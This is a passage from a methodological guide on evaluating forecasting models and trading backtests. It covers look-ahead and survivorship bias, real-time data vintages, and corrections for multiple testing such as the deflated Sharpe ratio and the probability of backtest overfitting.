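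Sometimes a poor test score leads the modeller to find a real bug, such as two swapped columns. The modeller should fix it but report the scores from before and after the fix, because people search harder for bugs after a bad result than after a good one. A run that crashes without revealing a score does not count as using the test set.

If no fresh data are available, researchers should label the result exploratory and say why, for example: "We chose this model after 14 evaluations on the same test set." The result can still justify collecting new data, but researchers should not present the score as an estimate of future performance.

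### What a report should disclose

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items for scientific studies that use machine learning, agreed by 19 researchers from several fields. In the three items on leakage, researchers are asked to justify that preparation and modelling used only the training data, explain how they handled duplicates and related cases, and argue that every feature is legitimate for the task. A researcher can answer all three in good faith and still miss a leak, but the answers give reviewers specific claims to check.

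The checklist's summary has no separate item for the number of times anyone scored the test set. For a claim about out-of-sample performance, a report should include that number along with the most relevant items from the checklist:

- the population and period that the claim covers, and the dates and sources of the training, validation and test data
- the number of independent cases, how often each outcome occurs, and any exclusions
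- every step from the raw data to the model's inputs, and which rows each step used
- all the models trained, how the researchers tuned them, and which data decided between them and when to stop training
- how often anyone looked at the test results, and what changed afterwards
- the main metric, whether the researchers chose it in advance, and the uncertainty of the score with the method used to calculate it
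- the baselines, and whether they received as much tuning as the new model
- the conditions in which the researchers do not expect the result to hold.

A report should include its code and the exact version of its data, or a synthetic substitute if the real data are private. Promises to share them later are unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose data were offered on request, and for 1,669 of them the data were not provided.

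## Making a trading backtest use only what was known at the time

A backtest can have purged training data, walk-forward splits and an unexamined test year, and still trade on information that did not yet exist. The split only controls which rows train the model. In each test row, every input must also be available before the assumed trade. Suppose a model trained on data up to 2019 uses closing prices from 3 March 2020 to pick shares, and the backtest buys them at that morning's opening prices. The split is correct, but the trade would have been impossible because the closing prices were not yet known.

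### A clean timeline

Daily price data usually contain five figures for each share: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, and the volume traded. Only the opening price is available when the market opens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Alpha Disappears*, therefore use the following order, where t is the decision day and h the horizon in trading days:

1. After the close of day t, compute the features from data up to that close and rank the shares.
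2. Buy at the open of day t + 1.
3. Measure the outcome from that same open to the open of day t + 1 + h.

The label is log(O(t+1+h) / O(t+1)), where O is the opening price. Suppose a share closes at 100 on Monday, opens at 103 on Tuesday and opens at 104 a week later. The return is about 1%. Measuring from Monday's close would give about 4%, but the overnight rise went to people who already owned the share.

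Using different prices for the signal and the purchase also protects against errors in recorded prices. Corporate bonds trade rarely, so their recorded prices are often slightly wrong. If a bond worth 100 has a recorded price of 99.5, a rule that buys cheap bonds will tend to pick it, and the backtest will show a gain when the recorded price returns to 100. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti, 2026) removed this effect by taking the two prices from different days. The monthly premium for a strategy based on the previous month's returns shrank from 0.99% to 0.09%.

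Papers often leave out when their trades take place. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems built on language models and found that only 47 reported this timing.

### What a single wrong rule can add

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of breaking the clean timeline. They used daily data from 2010 to 2024 on 439 US shares from the S&P 500 index and 186 Chinese shares from the CSI 300. Six types of model ranked the shares each day, and the backtest held the top tenth in equal amounts. The tests ran year by year from 2016 to 2024, with horizons of five and 20 days and a trading cost of 0.05% of turnover. The researchers then changed one rule at a time:

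- **Centred features:** rolling statistics, such as averages, include data from up to three days after the decision.
- **Same-day open:** the signal uses all of day t's data, but the backtest buys at that day's open.
- **Same-day close:** the backtest buys at the same closing price that the signal uses.
- **Global normalization:** the scaling of each feature uses the whole sample.
- **Future correlations:** links between shares come from returns both before and after the decision.

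The table shows the clean Sharpe ratio at the five-day horizon and how much each error added to it. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and the momentum rule ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days.

| Shares and model | Clean | Centred features | Same-day open | Same-day close | Global normalization | Future correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
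| US, momentum | 0.49 | 0.00 | +5.41 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| US, ridge regression | 0.68 | +19.43 | +21.65 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| US, boosted trees | 0.57 | +20.11 | +22.83 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| US, graph network | 0.33 | +18.83 | +21.06 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| US, LSTM | 0.25 | +4.67 | +4.26 | +0.21 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| US, Transformer | −0.20 | +9.19 | +6.09 | +0.41 | +0.38 | +0.26 |
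| China, ridge regression | 0.84 | +21.70 | +26.16 | −0.16 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

Nobody could earn a Sharpe ratio of 20 this way. A portfolio of large shares typically has a volatility of 15 to 20% a year, so a ratio of 20 would mean average returns of 300 to 400% a year. The figures measure how much the backtest gains from future information, not how well the model forecasts. An error in one feature out of many would probably raise the ratio much less, so the result could look like a good strategy.

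Buying at the same-day open raises the backtest's returns so much because the backtest picks the day's winners after the close and buys them at the morning price. If shares' moves during the day have a standard deviation of 1% around their average, the best tenth beat the average by about 1.75%. A backtest that earns even part of this every day will show enormous profits.

The centred features did not affect the momentum rule, which does not use them. Its 20-day return uses no prices from after day t, but it does include day t's return. A share that rises on day t therefore moves up the ranking, and buying at that day's open captures the rise. If daily returns are independent, the 20-day return has a correlation of about √(1/20), or 0.22, with the last day's return. This fits the results, in which the momentum rule gained a quarter as much as ridge regression.

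Buying at the same close that the signal uses is also unrealistic, because that price is final only when trading ends. This error adds little to the measured performance because the return is counted from that close, after all the data in the signal. Across all models, both markets and both horizons, this error and the other two weak ones changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.31 and +0.48. An increase of 0.48 would matter to an investor when clean ratios are below 1, but the changes go in both directions and average about 0.1 or less, so most of them could be noise.

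Zhang and colleagues conclude that boosted trees and graph networks are the most sensitive to these errors. But the LSTM and Transformer each trained for only one epoch on at most 12,000 examples, so they may have gained less from the errors only because they had learned less.

Raising the assumed trading costs does not expose the large errors. At ten times the original cost, the clean ratio for ridge regression on US shares fell to −2.43, while the ratios with centred features and with the same-day open were both still above 14. Checking individual years does not expose them either, because both errors raised the ridge regression's ratio in all nine years in both markets.

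### Testing whether later data change the signal

A more direct check is to alter all data that became available after the assumed trade, run the whole pipeline again, and compare the signals for that date:

```python
before = run_pipeline(data).loc[t]

changed = data.copy()
later = changed["available_at"] > trade_time
noise = rng.uniform(0.5, 1.5, size=(later.sum(), len(fields)))
changed.loc[later, fields] *= noise

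after = run_pipeline(changed).loc[t]
assert before.equals(after)
```

`fields` lists the numeric columns. Both runs need the same random seed. They must also include feature preparation and training, or the test will miss errors such as global normalization. The cutoff must be the time of the trade. If the backtest buys at the open of day t but the modeller alters only data from day t + 1 onwards, the test will miss a signal that uses data from later on day t.

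Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this test on ridge regression for 2024. Altering later data did not change the clean signal but substantially changed the signal with centred features. To test the same-day open, they replaced the day's high, low, close and volume, which are not available at the open, with values known by then. The clean results barely changed, but the Sharpe ratio of the faulty backtest fell by 35 on US shares and 20 on Chinese ones.

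A changed signal proves that there is a leak, but the test can also miss one. The modeller may have tested the wrong dates, since some leaks affect the signal only on certain days, such as when a weekly figure enters the data one day early. The alteration may also be too small to matter. If a rule depends only on whether tomorrow's price is above 50, a change that leaves the price above 50 won't affect the signal. The test is therefore worth repeating on many dates, especially around data releases, with both large and small changes. Even then, it cannot detect what a pretrained language model learned about the test period during training.

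### Look-ahead as a property that software can check

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, proposes to prove the absence of look-ahead instead of searching for examples of it. The definition comes from computer security, where a program is safe if changing its secret inputs can never change its public outputs. Likewise, a backtest pipeline is free of look-ahead if changing data that become available after time t can never change the decision at t.

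Fonseca's checker gives each piece of data an availability time, separate from the period the data describe. Profits for the quarter ending 31 March might become available on 10 May. When a step combines several inputs, its result takes the latest of their availability times. A ratio of the 2 April share price to those profits is therefore available only from 10 May, and the checker rejects any 3 April decision that uses it. Relabelling the profits as March data doesn't change this, because the checker keeps their original availability time.

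No program can determine, for every possible pipeline, whether it uses data before they were available. Fonseca proves this by constructing pipelines that leak only if a given computer program eventually stops, which no general method can determine. In these pipelines, the values of some data determine when other data become available. Real pipelines rarely need this feature, because publication schedules usually fix when data become available. Without it, a program can check for leaks in time proportional to the pipeline's length.

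Fonseca compared the checker with two existing kinds of test on 53 small pipelines, 33 of which had leaks. One kind altered later data, as above, and the other compared results from shifted windows of data.

| Method | Leaks missed, out of 33 | Clean pipelines rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0 | 15 |
| Altering later data | 18 | 0 |
| Comparing shifted windows | 33 | 0 |

Fonseca designed these pipelines to be difficult, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary backtests. The 15 false alarms came from pipelines that read a future value but whose output did not depend on it, for instance because they subtracted it from itself. The main practical limit is that the checker works only on programs written in its own small language, so someone would have to translate an ordinary Python backtest first. It also assumes that the availability times supplied with the data are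 correct.

### Today's index members applied to the past

Some errors are in the data before modelling starts, so splitting the data correctly can't fix them. For example, a backtest on the S&P 500 might use the current list of members for every past year. Companies usually join the index after growing and leave it after shrinking, so the current list favours shares that have done well.

Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann (2008), in *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, measured this effect with two equally weighted portfolios of 500 shares, held from January 2001 to December 2006. The portfolio of companies in the index at the start of the period returned 2.3% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.1, while the portfolio of those in the index at the end returned 6.4% a year, with a ratio of 0.4. Neither used forecasts, so even a rule that picked shares at random from the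 2006 list would, on average, appear to have an advantage of about four percentage points a year. In a comparison of the 500 largest US companies over ten-year periods from 1926 to 2006, the gap reached eight points a year, although it was not statistically significant in the first two decades.

*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2026) reports a similar gap for an Indian index of small companies. From 2016 to 2025, the current members returned 26.17% a year, and all 1,437 companies that had ever been members returned 21.23%. The Sharpe ratios were closer, at 1.160 and 1.063. These figures are less reliable because Ranse had no official record of past members and estimated the list from the value of shares traded. The wider portfolio also appears to include companies before they joined the index, when an investor could not have known they would join.

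The remedy is a membership list with the dates each company joined and left. Without one, the modeller can define the group by a rule that uses only data available at the time, such as taking the 500 largest companies on each decision date.

### Companies that have disappeared

A database that contains only companies still trading today has a similar problem, called survivorship bias. Suppose 90 of 100 companies gain 10% and the other ten go bankrupt, leaving their shares worthless. An investor who held equal amounts of all 100 would lose 1%, but a backtest on the survivors would show a gain of 10%. The bias is worst for rules that buy shares after a steep fall, because the database includes only the companies that recovered.

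Companies often disappear from the market. Daniel and colleagues found that a quarter of US-listed companies had disappeared within 3.3 years and three quarters within 14. In Ranse's Indian data, 16.1% of the companies had left the stock exchange by the end of the nine-year period. Xia and colleagues found that only 48 of the 80 trading systems they reviewed reported any control for survivorship bias.

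Even with a complete database, a backtest favours survivors if the modeller drops companies without a full price history. The US data in *When Alpha Disappears* cover 439 companies, and at least 422 have prices on every day from 2010 to 2024, so nearly all of them survived the whole period. The clean Sharpe ratio of 0.68 may therefore be too high. The increases from the timing errors are more reliable, because each comparison uses the same shares. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not reconstruct which shares were eligible at each date.

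The safe approach is to choose from all companies trading on the decision date and follow each chosen company until the trade ends, counting any final loss. Dickerson and colleagues do this for bonds, keeping them in the data after a default.

### Accounts and economic figures before publication

Companies publish their accounts weeks after the quarter ends. A backtest that uses first-quarter profits on 1 April has information that the market may not receive until May. The trading system in *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) treats each financial statement as available 60 days after the period ends. If a company announces earnings after the market closes, the system can use them only from the next business day. A fixed delay is simple, but it is too short for companies that report late, and it does not help if the database has replaced the original figures with later corrections.

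Government statistics have the same two problems. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) gives the example of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022, which was first published as −1.4%, revised to −1.5% a month later and eventually revised to −1.6%. A backtest of a trade in early June 2022 should use −1.5%, the latest figure published by then. Modellers can look up such figures in ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that stores each published version, or vintage, with its release date.

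*Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror* (Ghysels, Horan and Moench, 2012) measured how much these problems inflate predictions of US government bond returns. The researchers combined 68 economic series from 1982 to 2007 into one index and added it to a regression that already used bond yields. On average, the series came out about 13 days after the month they describe. The table shows the adjusted R², the share of the variation in returns that the regression explains, corrected for the number of predictors.

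| Predictors | Two-year notes | Five-year notes |
|---|---|---|
| Yields only | 18% | 19% |
| Yields and final revised figures | 26% | 24% |
| Yields and figures available at the time | 21% | 21% |

Economic data seem to add eight percentage points for two-year notes and five for five-year notes with revised figures, but only three and two with the figures available at the time. More than half of the apparent contribution therefore came from information that investors didn't have. These results are in-sample, but Ghysels and colleagues found a similar decline in an out-of-sample test. Some real predictive power may remain, since *Are bond returns predictable with real time macro data* (2023) finds, with a different method, that figures available at the time help to forecast bond returns out of sample.

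Revised data do not always inflate results. Agyekum and Obese forecast US inflation with eight models and found little difference in accuracy between revised and original data. However, one model relied heavily on a single measure of consumer prices when using the revised data and hardly at all when using the original data.

That second result may partly reflect an error in handling vintages. Their revisions to annual economic growth reach 15 percentage points, which is implausible for ordinary corrections. A more likely cause is a change of base year, which rescales a whole series. If a new base year multiplies every figure by 1.1, dividing this year's new figure by last year's old one adds about ten points of false growth. Each growth rate should therefore be calculated from two figures in the same vintage.

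### Adjusted prices and capped returns

Price histories can also contain later information. When a company splits each share into ten, data suppliers often divide all its earlier prices by ten to keep the series continuous. If a share cost 100 in 2015 and was split this way in 2020, its stored 2015 price becomes 10. Companies often split their shares after a large rise, so a low stored price can signal future gains. Fonseca's checker would accept this price because its date is 2015.

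In *Adjustment-Anchor Dependence in Formulaic Alpha Languages*, Tu, Xiang and Huang (2026) tested trading formulas that five published methods had found in Chinese share data. About 14% of the average correlation between the formulas' scores and returns over the next 20 days came from adjusting prices for later splits and dividends. Formulas that use only ratios of a share's own prices, such as today's price divided by the price 20 days ago, are unaffected because the adjustment cancels out.

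Capping extreme returns can also let future information into a backtest. If losses are capped at 20% and a bond loses 60%, the backtest records a 20% loss, but a real investor would have lost 60%. Dickerson and colleagues examined a strategy that buys bonds with high returns over the past six months. Its premium fell from 0.30% a month to zero without the caps, which earlier researchers had calculated from the full sample and applied unevenly to gains and losses. Global normalization did almost no harm in *When Alpha Disappears* because it only rescaled the inputs, whereas these caps changed the profits.

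After correcting a data error, the modeller should repeat the whole search for a strategy, because only rescoring the old strategy can understate the error's effect. Tu and colleagues found a wrong entry in a public list of index members that affected at most 0.1% of the data used in their search. Correcting it changed the scores of the existing formulas only slightly, but a new search on the corrected data produced noticeably different formulas.

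## Correcting a backtest for the number of strategies tried

A backtest that trades only on information available at the time can still look too good if the researcher ran many backtests and kept the best. For a strategy with no skill, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y, where y is the length of the record in years. Five years of returns give a standard error of about 0.45. By the earlier formula for the best of K scores, the best of 100 independent strategies without skill will then have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 on average. Switching from monthly to daily returns does not help, because the standard error depends on the number of years.

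In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) ran 400 searches for trading rules on random prices. Each rule bought or sold on a fixed day of the month and closed the position after a set number of days or a set loss. In half the searches, the program tried 55,000 combinations of these settings. The winning rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9, but fell to around zero when the same rules were run on new random prices.

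### The minimum backtest length

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how long a backtest must be to keep the effect of luck below a chosen level. Suppose a researcher tries N independent strategies without skill and wants the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of no more than S on average. The minimum length in years is

(m_N / S)²,

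where m_N is the same factor as in the best-of-K formula. A simpler upper limit is 2 ln N / S².

| Independent strategies | Average best ratio in five years | Years needed for S = 1 | Years needed for S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 45 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 42 |

With five years of data, the limit for S = 1 is therefore 45 strategies. The best of 45 worthless strategies has an average ratio of 1.0, but it exceeds 1.0 in only about 44% of searches. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 235 independent strategies, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1.

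Bailey and colleagues call staying within the limit a necessary but not sufficient condition for a trustworthy result. Luck alone would be expected to produce a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 for the best of 45 strategies tried on five years of data. Weak strategies are hard to confirm even without a search. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) calculates that a single strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to be distinguished from noise with 99.9% confidence.

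### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum length depends only on the number of trials and the target. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a statistic for judging one particular winner, which also allows for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. It compares the winner's ratio with a threshold, SR₀, which is the ratio that the best of N unskilled trials would reach on average:

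SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹ its inverse, γ about 0.577 and e about 2.718. The other inputs are:

- SR, the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, if the returns are daily)
- N, the number of independent trials, and V, the variance of their Sharpe ratios
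- T, the number of returns in the winner's record
- γ₃, the skewness of those returns, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains
- γ₄, their kurtosis, which is 3 for normal returns and higher when extreme returns are more common.

Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,250 trading days. The trials' annual ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the winner's daily returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10. Dividing by √250 gives a daily ratio of 0.095. The threshold is 0.45 × 2.53, or 1.14 a year, which is 0.072 a day. The statistic is then

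DSR = Φ( (0.095 − 0.072) × 35.3 / 1.056 ) = Φ(0.76) = 0.78.

Researchers usually require at least 0.95, so this strategy fails. It would have needed an annual ratio of about 1.93. The result depends heavily on how many trials the researcher admits to:

| Trials counted | Threshold, annual | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.53 |

Skewness and kurtosis matter little in this case, since normal returns would give a DSR of 0.79. They matter more when the Sharpe ratio per period is larger. With 60 monthly returns that have the same skewness and kurtosis, the DSR would be 0.72, compared with 0.78 for normal returns.

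*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluates trading strategies on 139 days of returns after 545 recorded trials. The resulting Sharpe ratio threshold is 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, far above any strategy in the study. The threshold is this high mainly because the record is short. A later round of exploration brought the count to 1,620 trials, but by the same formula this raises the threshold by only about a tenth.

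A DSR of 0.78 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equals the threshold would do worse than this one 78% of the time, not that this strategy has a 78% chance of being good. The DSR is much harder to pass than a test of whether luck could explain the result. The best of 100 unskilled strategies reaches a ratio of 1.5 in only about 4% of five-year searches, so a test based on that probability would accept the winner at the 5% level, while the DSR rejects it.

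The usual cutoff of 0.95 is therefore stricter than it seems. If 100 independent strategies have no skill and normally distributed returns, the best one passes in about 0.15% of searches, not 5%. But good strategies usually fail as well. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 would reach the required 1.93 over five years only about 2% of the time.

Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* takes the more conventional approach of converting the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio (the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years) and adjusting its significance for the number of tests. In the example, the t-ratio is 3.35, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0008. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, here 100, to give 0.08. In a single test, that p-value would correspond to an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.78, so the adjustment roughly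 halves the reported 1.5.

### Which trials to count

All these methods need a count of trials, which Bailey and colleagues observe that researchers almost never report. It is also unclear what to count. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) notes that it is hard to know which of an analyst's looks at the data were really tests.

The earlier rule of counting everything the researcher could have selected still helps. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) applies it to a trading system built on a language model, where four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times produces 60 records. A researcher who ranks configurations by their five-run average chooses among 12 candidates, but one who reports the best single run chooses among 60. Testing a configuration on more assets does not automatically add trials. The log should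 include failures, changes made after someone looked at returns, and decisions about when to stop searching.

Variants of one idea usually make and lose money on the same days, so a raw count overstates the number of independent trials. In an example from *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, a search over 8,800 monthly trading rules on about four years of random prices found a best Sharpe ratio of 1.27. If the rules had been independent, the expected best ratio would have been about 1.9. A best ratio of 1.27 would be expected from about 100 independent rules, although a single search gives only a rough estimate of that number.

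Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in the trials' returns. Another option is to group trials with similar returns and count the groups. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) studied searches in which language models proposed and revised trading strategies, and found that 100 trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. That difference would decide the outcome in the worked example, where the DSR is 0.78 with 100 trials and 0.97 with seven.

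A researcher can easily correct for correlation twice. When every pair of trials is equally correlated, the correlation already lowers V, the variance of their Sharpe ratios, so the full trial count gives the right threshold. A researcher who replaces 100 trials with seven groups should therefore calculate V from one Sharpe ratio per group, or use the theoretical variance for unskilled strategies, which is about 1/T for per-period Sharpe ratios measured over T periods.

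The dependence on V also means that adding mediocre variants can lower the threshold. Suppose the researcher in the example adds 100 variants whose ratios all equal the average. Doubling the count would by itself raise the threshold slightly, but the standard deviation of the ratios drops from 0.45 to 0.32. The annual threshold therefore falls from 1.14 to 0.88, even though the winner is unchanged. Gençay calls this variance dilution and proposes two defences: setting a minimum value for V before the search begins, and never letting the threshold fall once it has risen.

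Gençay applied the threshold during the search instead of afterwards. The system reported no strategy worth certifying in 36 of 37 searches with the threshold, but reported one in all 16 searches without it. In every group of searches, the confidence interval for the selected strategies' later Sharpe ratio included zero, so the later data could not show that the strategies had any value, though this does not prove they were worthless. The threshold thus affected the system's reports more than the strategies it found.

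### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different method asks whether choosing the best strategy on part of the data helps on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define this probability, or PBO, as the chance that the strategy with the best score on the data used for selection falls below the median on other data. They estimate it as follows:

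1. Put the returns of all N trials in a table, with one column per trial and one row per date.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, usually 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks, and find the trial with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank that trial among all N on the other half.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870.
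6. Calculate the share of these splits in which the winner ranked at or below the median.

An invented example with four blocks and three strategies shows the procedure. It uses total percentage returns instead of Sharpe ratios to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −3 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 4 | 3 |

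Strategy 1 wins on A and B with 10%, but comes last on C and D with −5%. Strategy 3 wins on C and D, but comes last on A and B. In the other four splits, strategy 2 wins on both halves. The winner on one half therefore falls below the median on the other in two of six splits, so the PBO is 33%.

This method resembles combinatorial purged cross-validation, but it only recombines the records of finished backtests, without retraining anything. It needs no formula for the effect of luck and no estimate of how many trials are independent.

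Bailey and colleagues tested the method by applying the same 8,800 monthly rules to two sets of artificial prices. The first was the random series from the earlier example. In the second, they raised the average return on the first five trading days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation, so there was a real pattern to find.

| Prices | Best Sharpe ratio | PBO | Splits in which the winner lost money on the other half |
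|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.27 | 55% | 53% |
| With a real monthly pattern | 1.54 | 13% | 13% |

The two Sharpe ratios are similar, but the PBO differs clearly between the cases. However, the team suggests rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%, which would have ruled out the real pattern as well. A useless selection process should give a PBO near 50% on average, since its winner is equally likely to land in either half of the ranking.

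The result for a single dataset can be far from that average. *Lucky Factors Presentation* (Harvey, 2015) describes 200 random series with no true return, the best of which had a Sharpe ratio of 1. None of them was significant after Harvey and Liu's correction, but the PBO was only 26%. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error at under one percentage point with 16 blocks. That estimate assumes the 12,870 splits are independent, but they all reuse the same 16 blocks, so the true uncertainty is much larger.

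The method has other limits, most of which its inventors acknowledge:

- **Incomplete records.** It needs the full, aligned return series of every trial, which researchers keep even less often than the number of trials. Leaving out rules that won on some blocks and failed on others makes the PBO too low. Adding hopeless rules also lowers it, because the winner then beats the median easily.
- **Similar strategies.** If all the candidates are equally good, the winner's rank on the other half is a matter of chance. The PBO will be high even though every candidate makes money.
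- **Faulty backtests.** A strategy that uses tomorrow's prices wins on every half of the data and gets an excellent PBO. The method does not detect wrong trading costs either, or a market change that comes after the data end.
- **Use as a target.** A researcher who searches for the strategy with the lowest PBO is overfitting to the PBO.

When a search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, Bailey and colleagues say that the table should contain only the search's final result, not the intermediate steps. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) instead includes every strategy that its search logged, and its software requires the table to have one column per trial. This prevents anyone from hiding trials. But if the early attempts of a search are much weaker than the later ones, including them could make the PBO look better than it should.

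"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" presents the PBO as an alternative to a held-out period, which it describes as unreliable for two main reasons. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in that period, and a held-out score does not reflect the number of strategies tried. The first objection is sound for historical data, but the second does not apply to a strategy that the researcher froze beforehand and scored once.

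### What happened to strategies after selection

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading strategies. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell et al., 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these strategies with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

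Overfitting is only part of the reason. Six months is also too short to measure a Sharpe ratio precisely, since the standard error over that period is about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even perfect estimates of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results.

The study also found that the more backtests a user had run for a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This is better evidence of selection. The best-of-K formula predicts this pattern, although the study was not an experiment and people with poor ideas may simply keep trying for longer. Some users also introduced look-ahead bias. The winner of the platform's first contest, for example, wrote in its forum that he had picked his shares by searching the web for the best performers of the backtest period. Counting his trials would not have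 exposed this bias.

Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine learning model on many backtest features, and it explained 17% of the variation in later performance on held-out strategies. Volatility and the largest past loss were more informative than the Sharpe ratio. A backtest can therefore help judge a strategy's risks even when its returns are a poor guide.

Investment banks have sold similar products to professional investors. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarizes a 2017 paper in which Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez followed 215 rule-based strategies from the backtest into live operation. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

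Only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well live as in the backtest. About half should have if the backtests had been unbiased and markets had stayed the same. Another 65 (30%) had a negative live ratio, compared with an expected 50% if none had any skill. The typical strategy was therefore probably worth something, but much less than its backtest suggested. *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) adds that the researchers selected the 215 strategies with enough data from a database of about 3,000, so the sample may not represent all such products.

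Picking the best backtest by luck could explain the whole fall in the Sharpe ratio, but only if the bank tried many strategies. With 10.7 years of data, the standard error is about 0.31, so the drop from 1.20 to 0.31 is 2.9 standard errors. If about 300 independent strategies had the same true ratio, the best backtest would be expected to exceed it by that much. A bank could easily run 300 backtests for a product, but it is much less likely to test 300 independent strategies.

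Bailey and colleagues show in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* that overfitted strategies can be expected to lose money, not just break even, when strong performance in one period tends to reverse in the next. Their simulations force every strategy to have the same total return, so a higher return in the first half means a lower one in the second. When returns are independent, the expected later return of an unskilled strategy is zero before costs. Their warning that a good backtest predicts losses therefore depends on whether a strategy's gains tend to reverse.

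### Other reasons for a fall in performance

A strategy can also disappoint for reasons that have nothing to do with the search. Other investors may crowd into the same trades, real trading may cost more than the backtest assumed, or markets may change. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | The strategy also does poorly on data that nobody used to choose it, such as earlier decades or other countries. |
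| Crowding | The strategy works on unused older data, then weakens as more money follows it. |
| Trading costs | The same code, run on the live dates, still shows a profit that the real account did not earn. |
| Changed markets | Unrelated strategies weaken at the same time, including ones chosen without a search. |

In the bank data, the ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest. This is consistent with overfitting, because complex strategies have more settings to tune. But complex strategies may also trade more and cost more to run, and the live records mostly cover the same decade, which included the 2008 financial crisis. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of the search.

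Comparing returns before and after publication helps to separate overfitting from crowding. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower than in the original papers between the end of each paper's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

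Few investors know about a predictor before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% drop in returns before publication as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Returns fell less in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which supports this explanation because predictors are harder to exploit in those shares. A general change in markets could still have contributed, although the papers appeared in many different years.

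Economists disagree about how many published predictors, or factors, are real. Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued that most were likely false because researchers had tested so many. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*. They rebuilt 153 factors with data from 93 countries and found that about 82% of those that had been significant in the original US studies still were.

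The two sides treat related factors differently. A standard correction raises the threshold for significance with every factor tested, whatever the results. Jensen and colleagues use a statistical model that pulls each estimate towards zero and towards the average of similar factors. If twenty ways of measuring whether a share is cheap all predict returns, the model treats each as evidence for the others instead of as another chance for a lucky result. The international data also give some protection against overfitting, because most of the original studies used only US shares.

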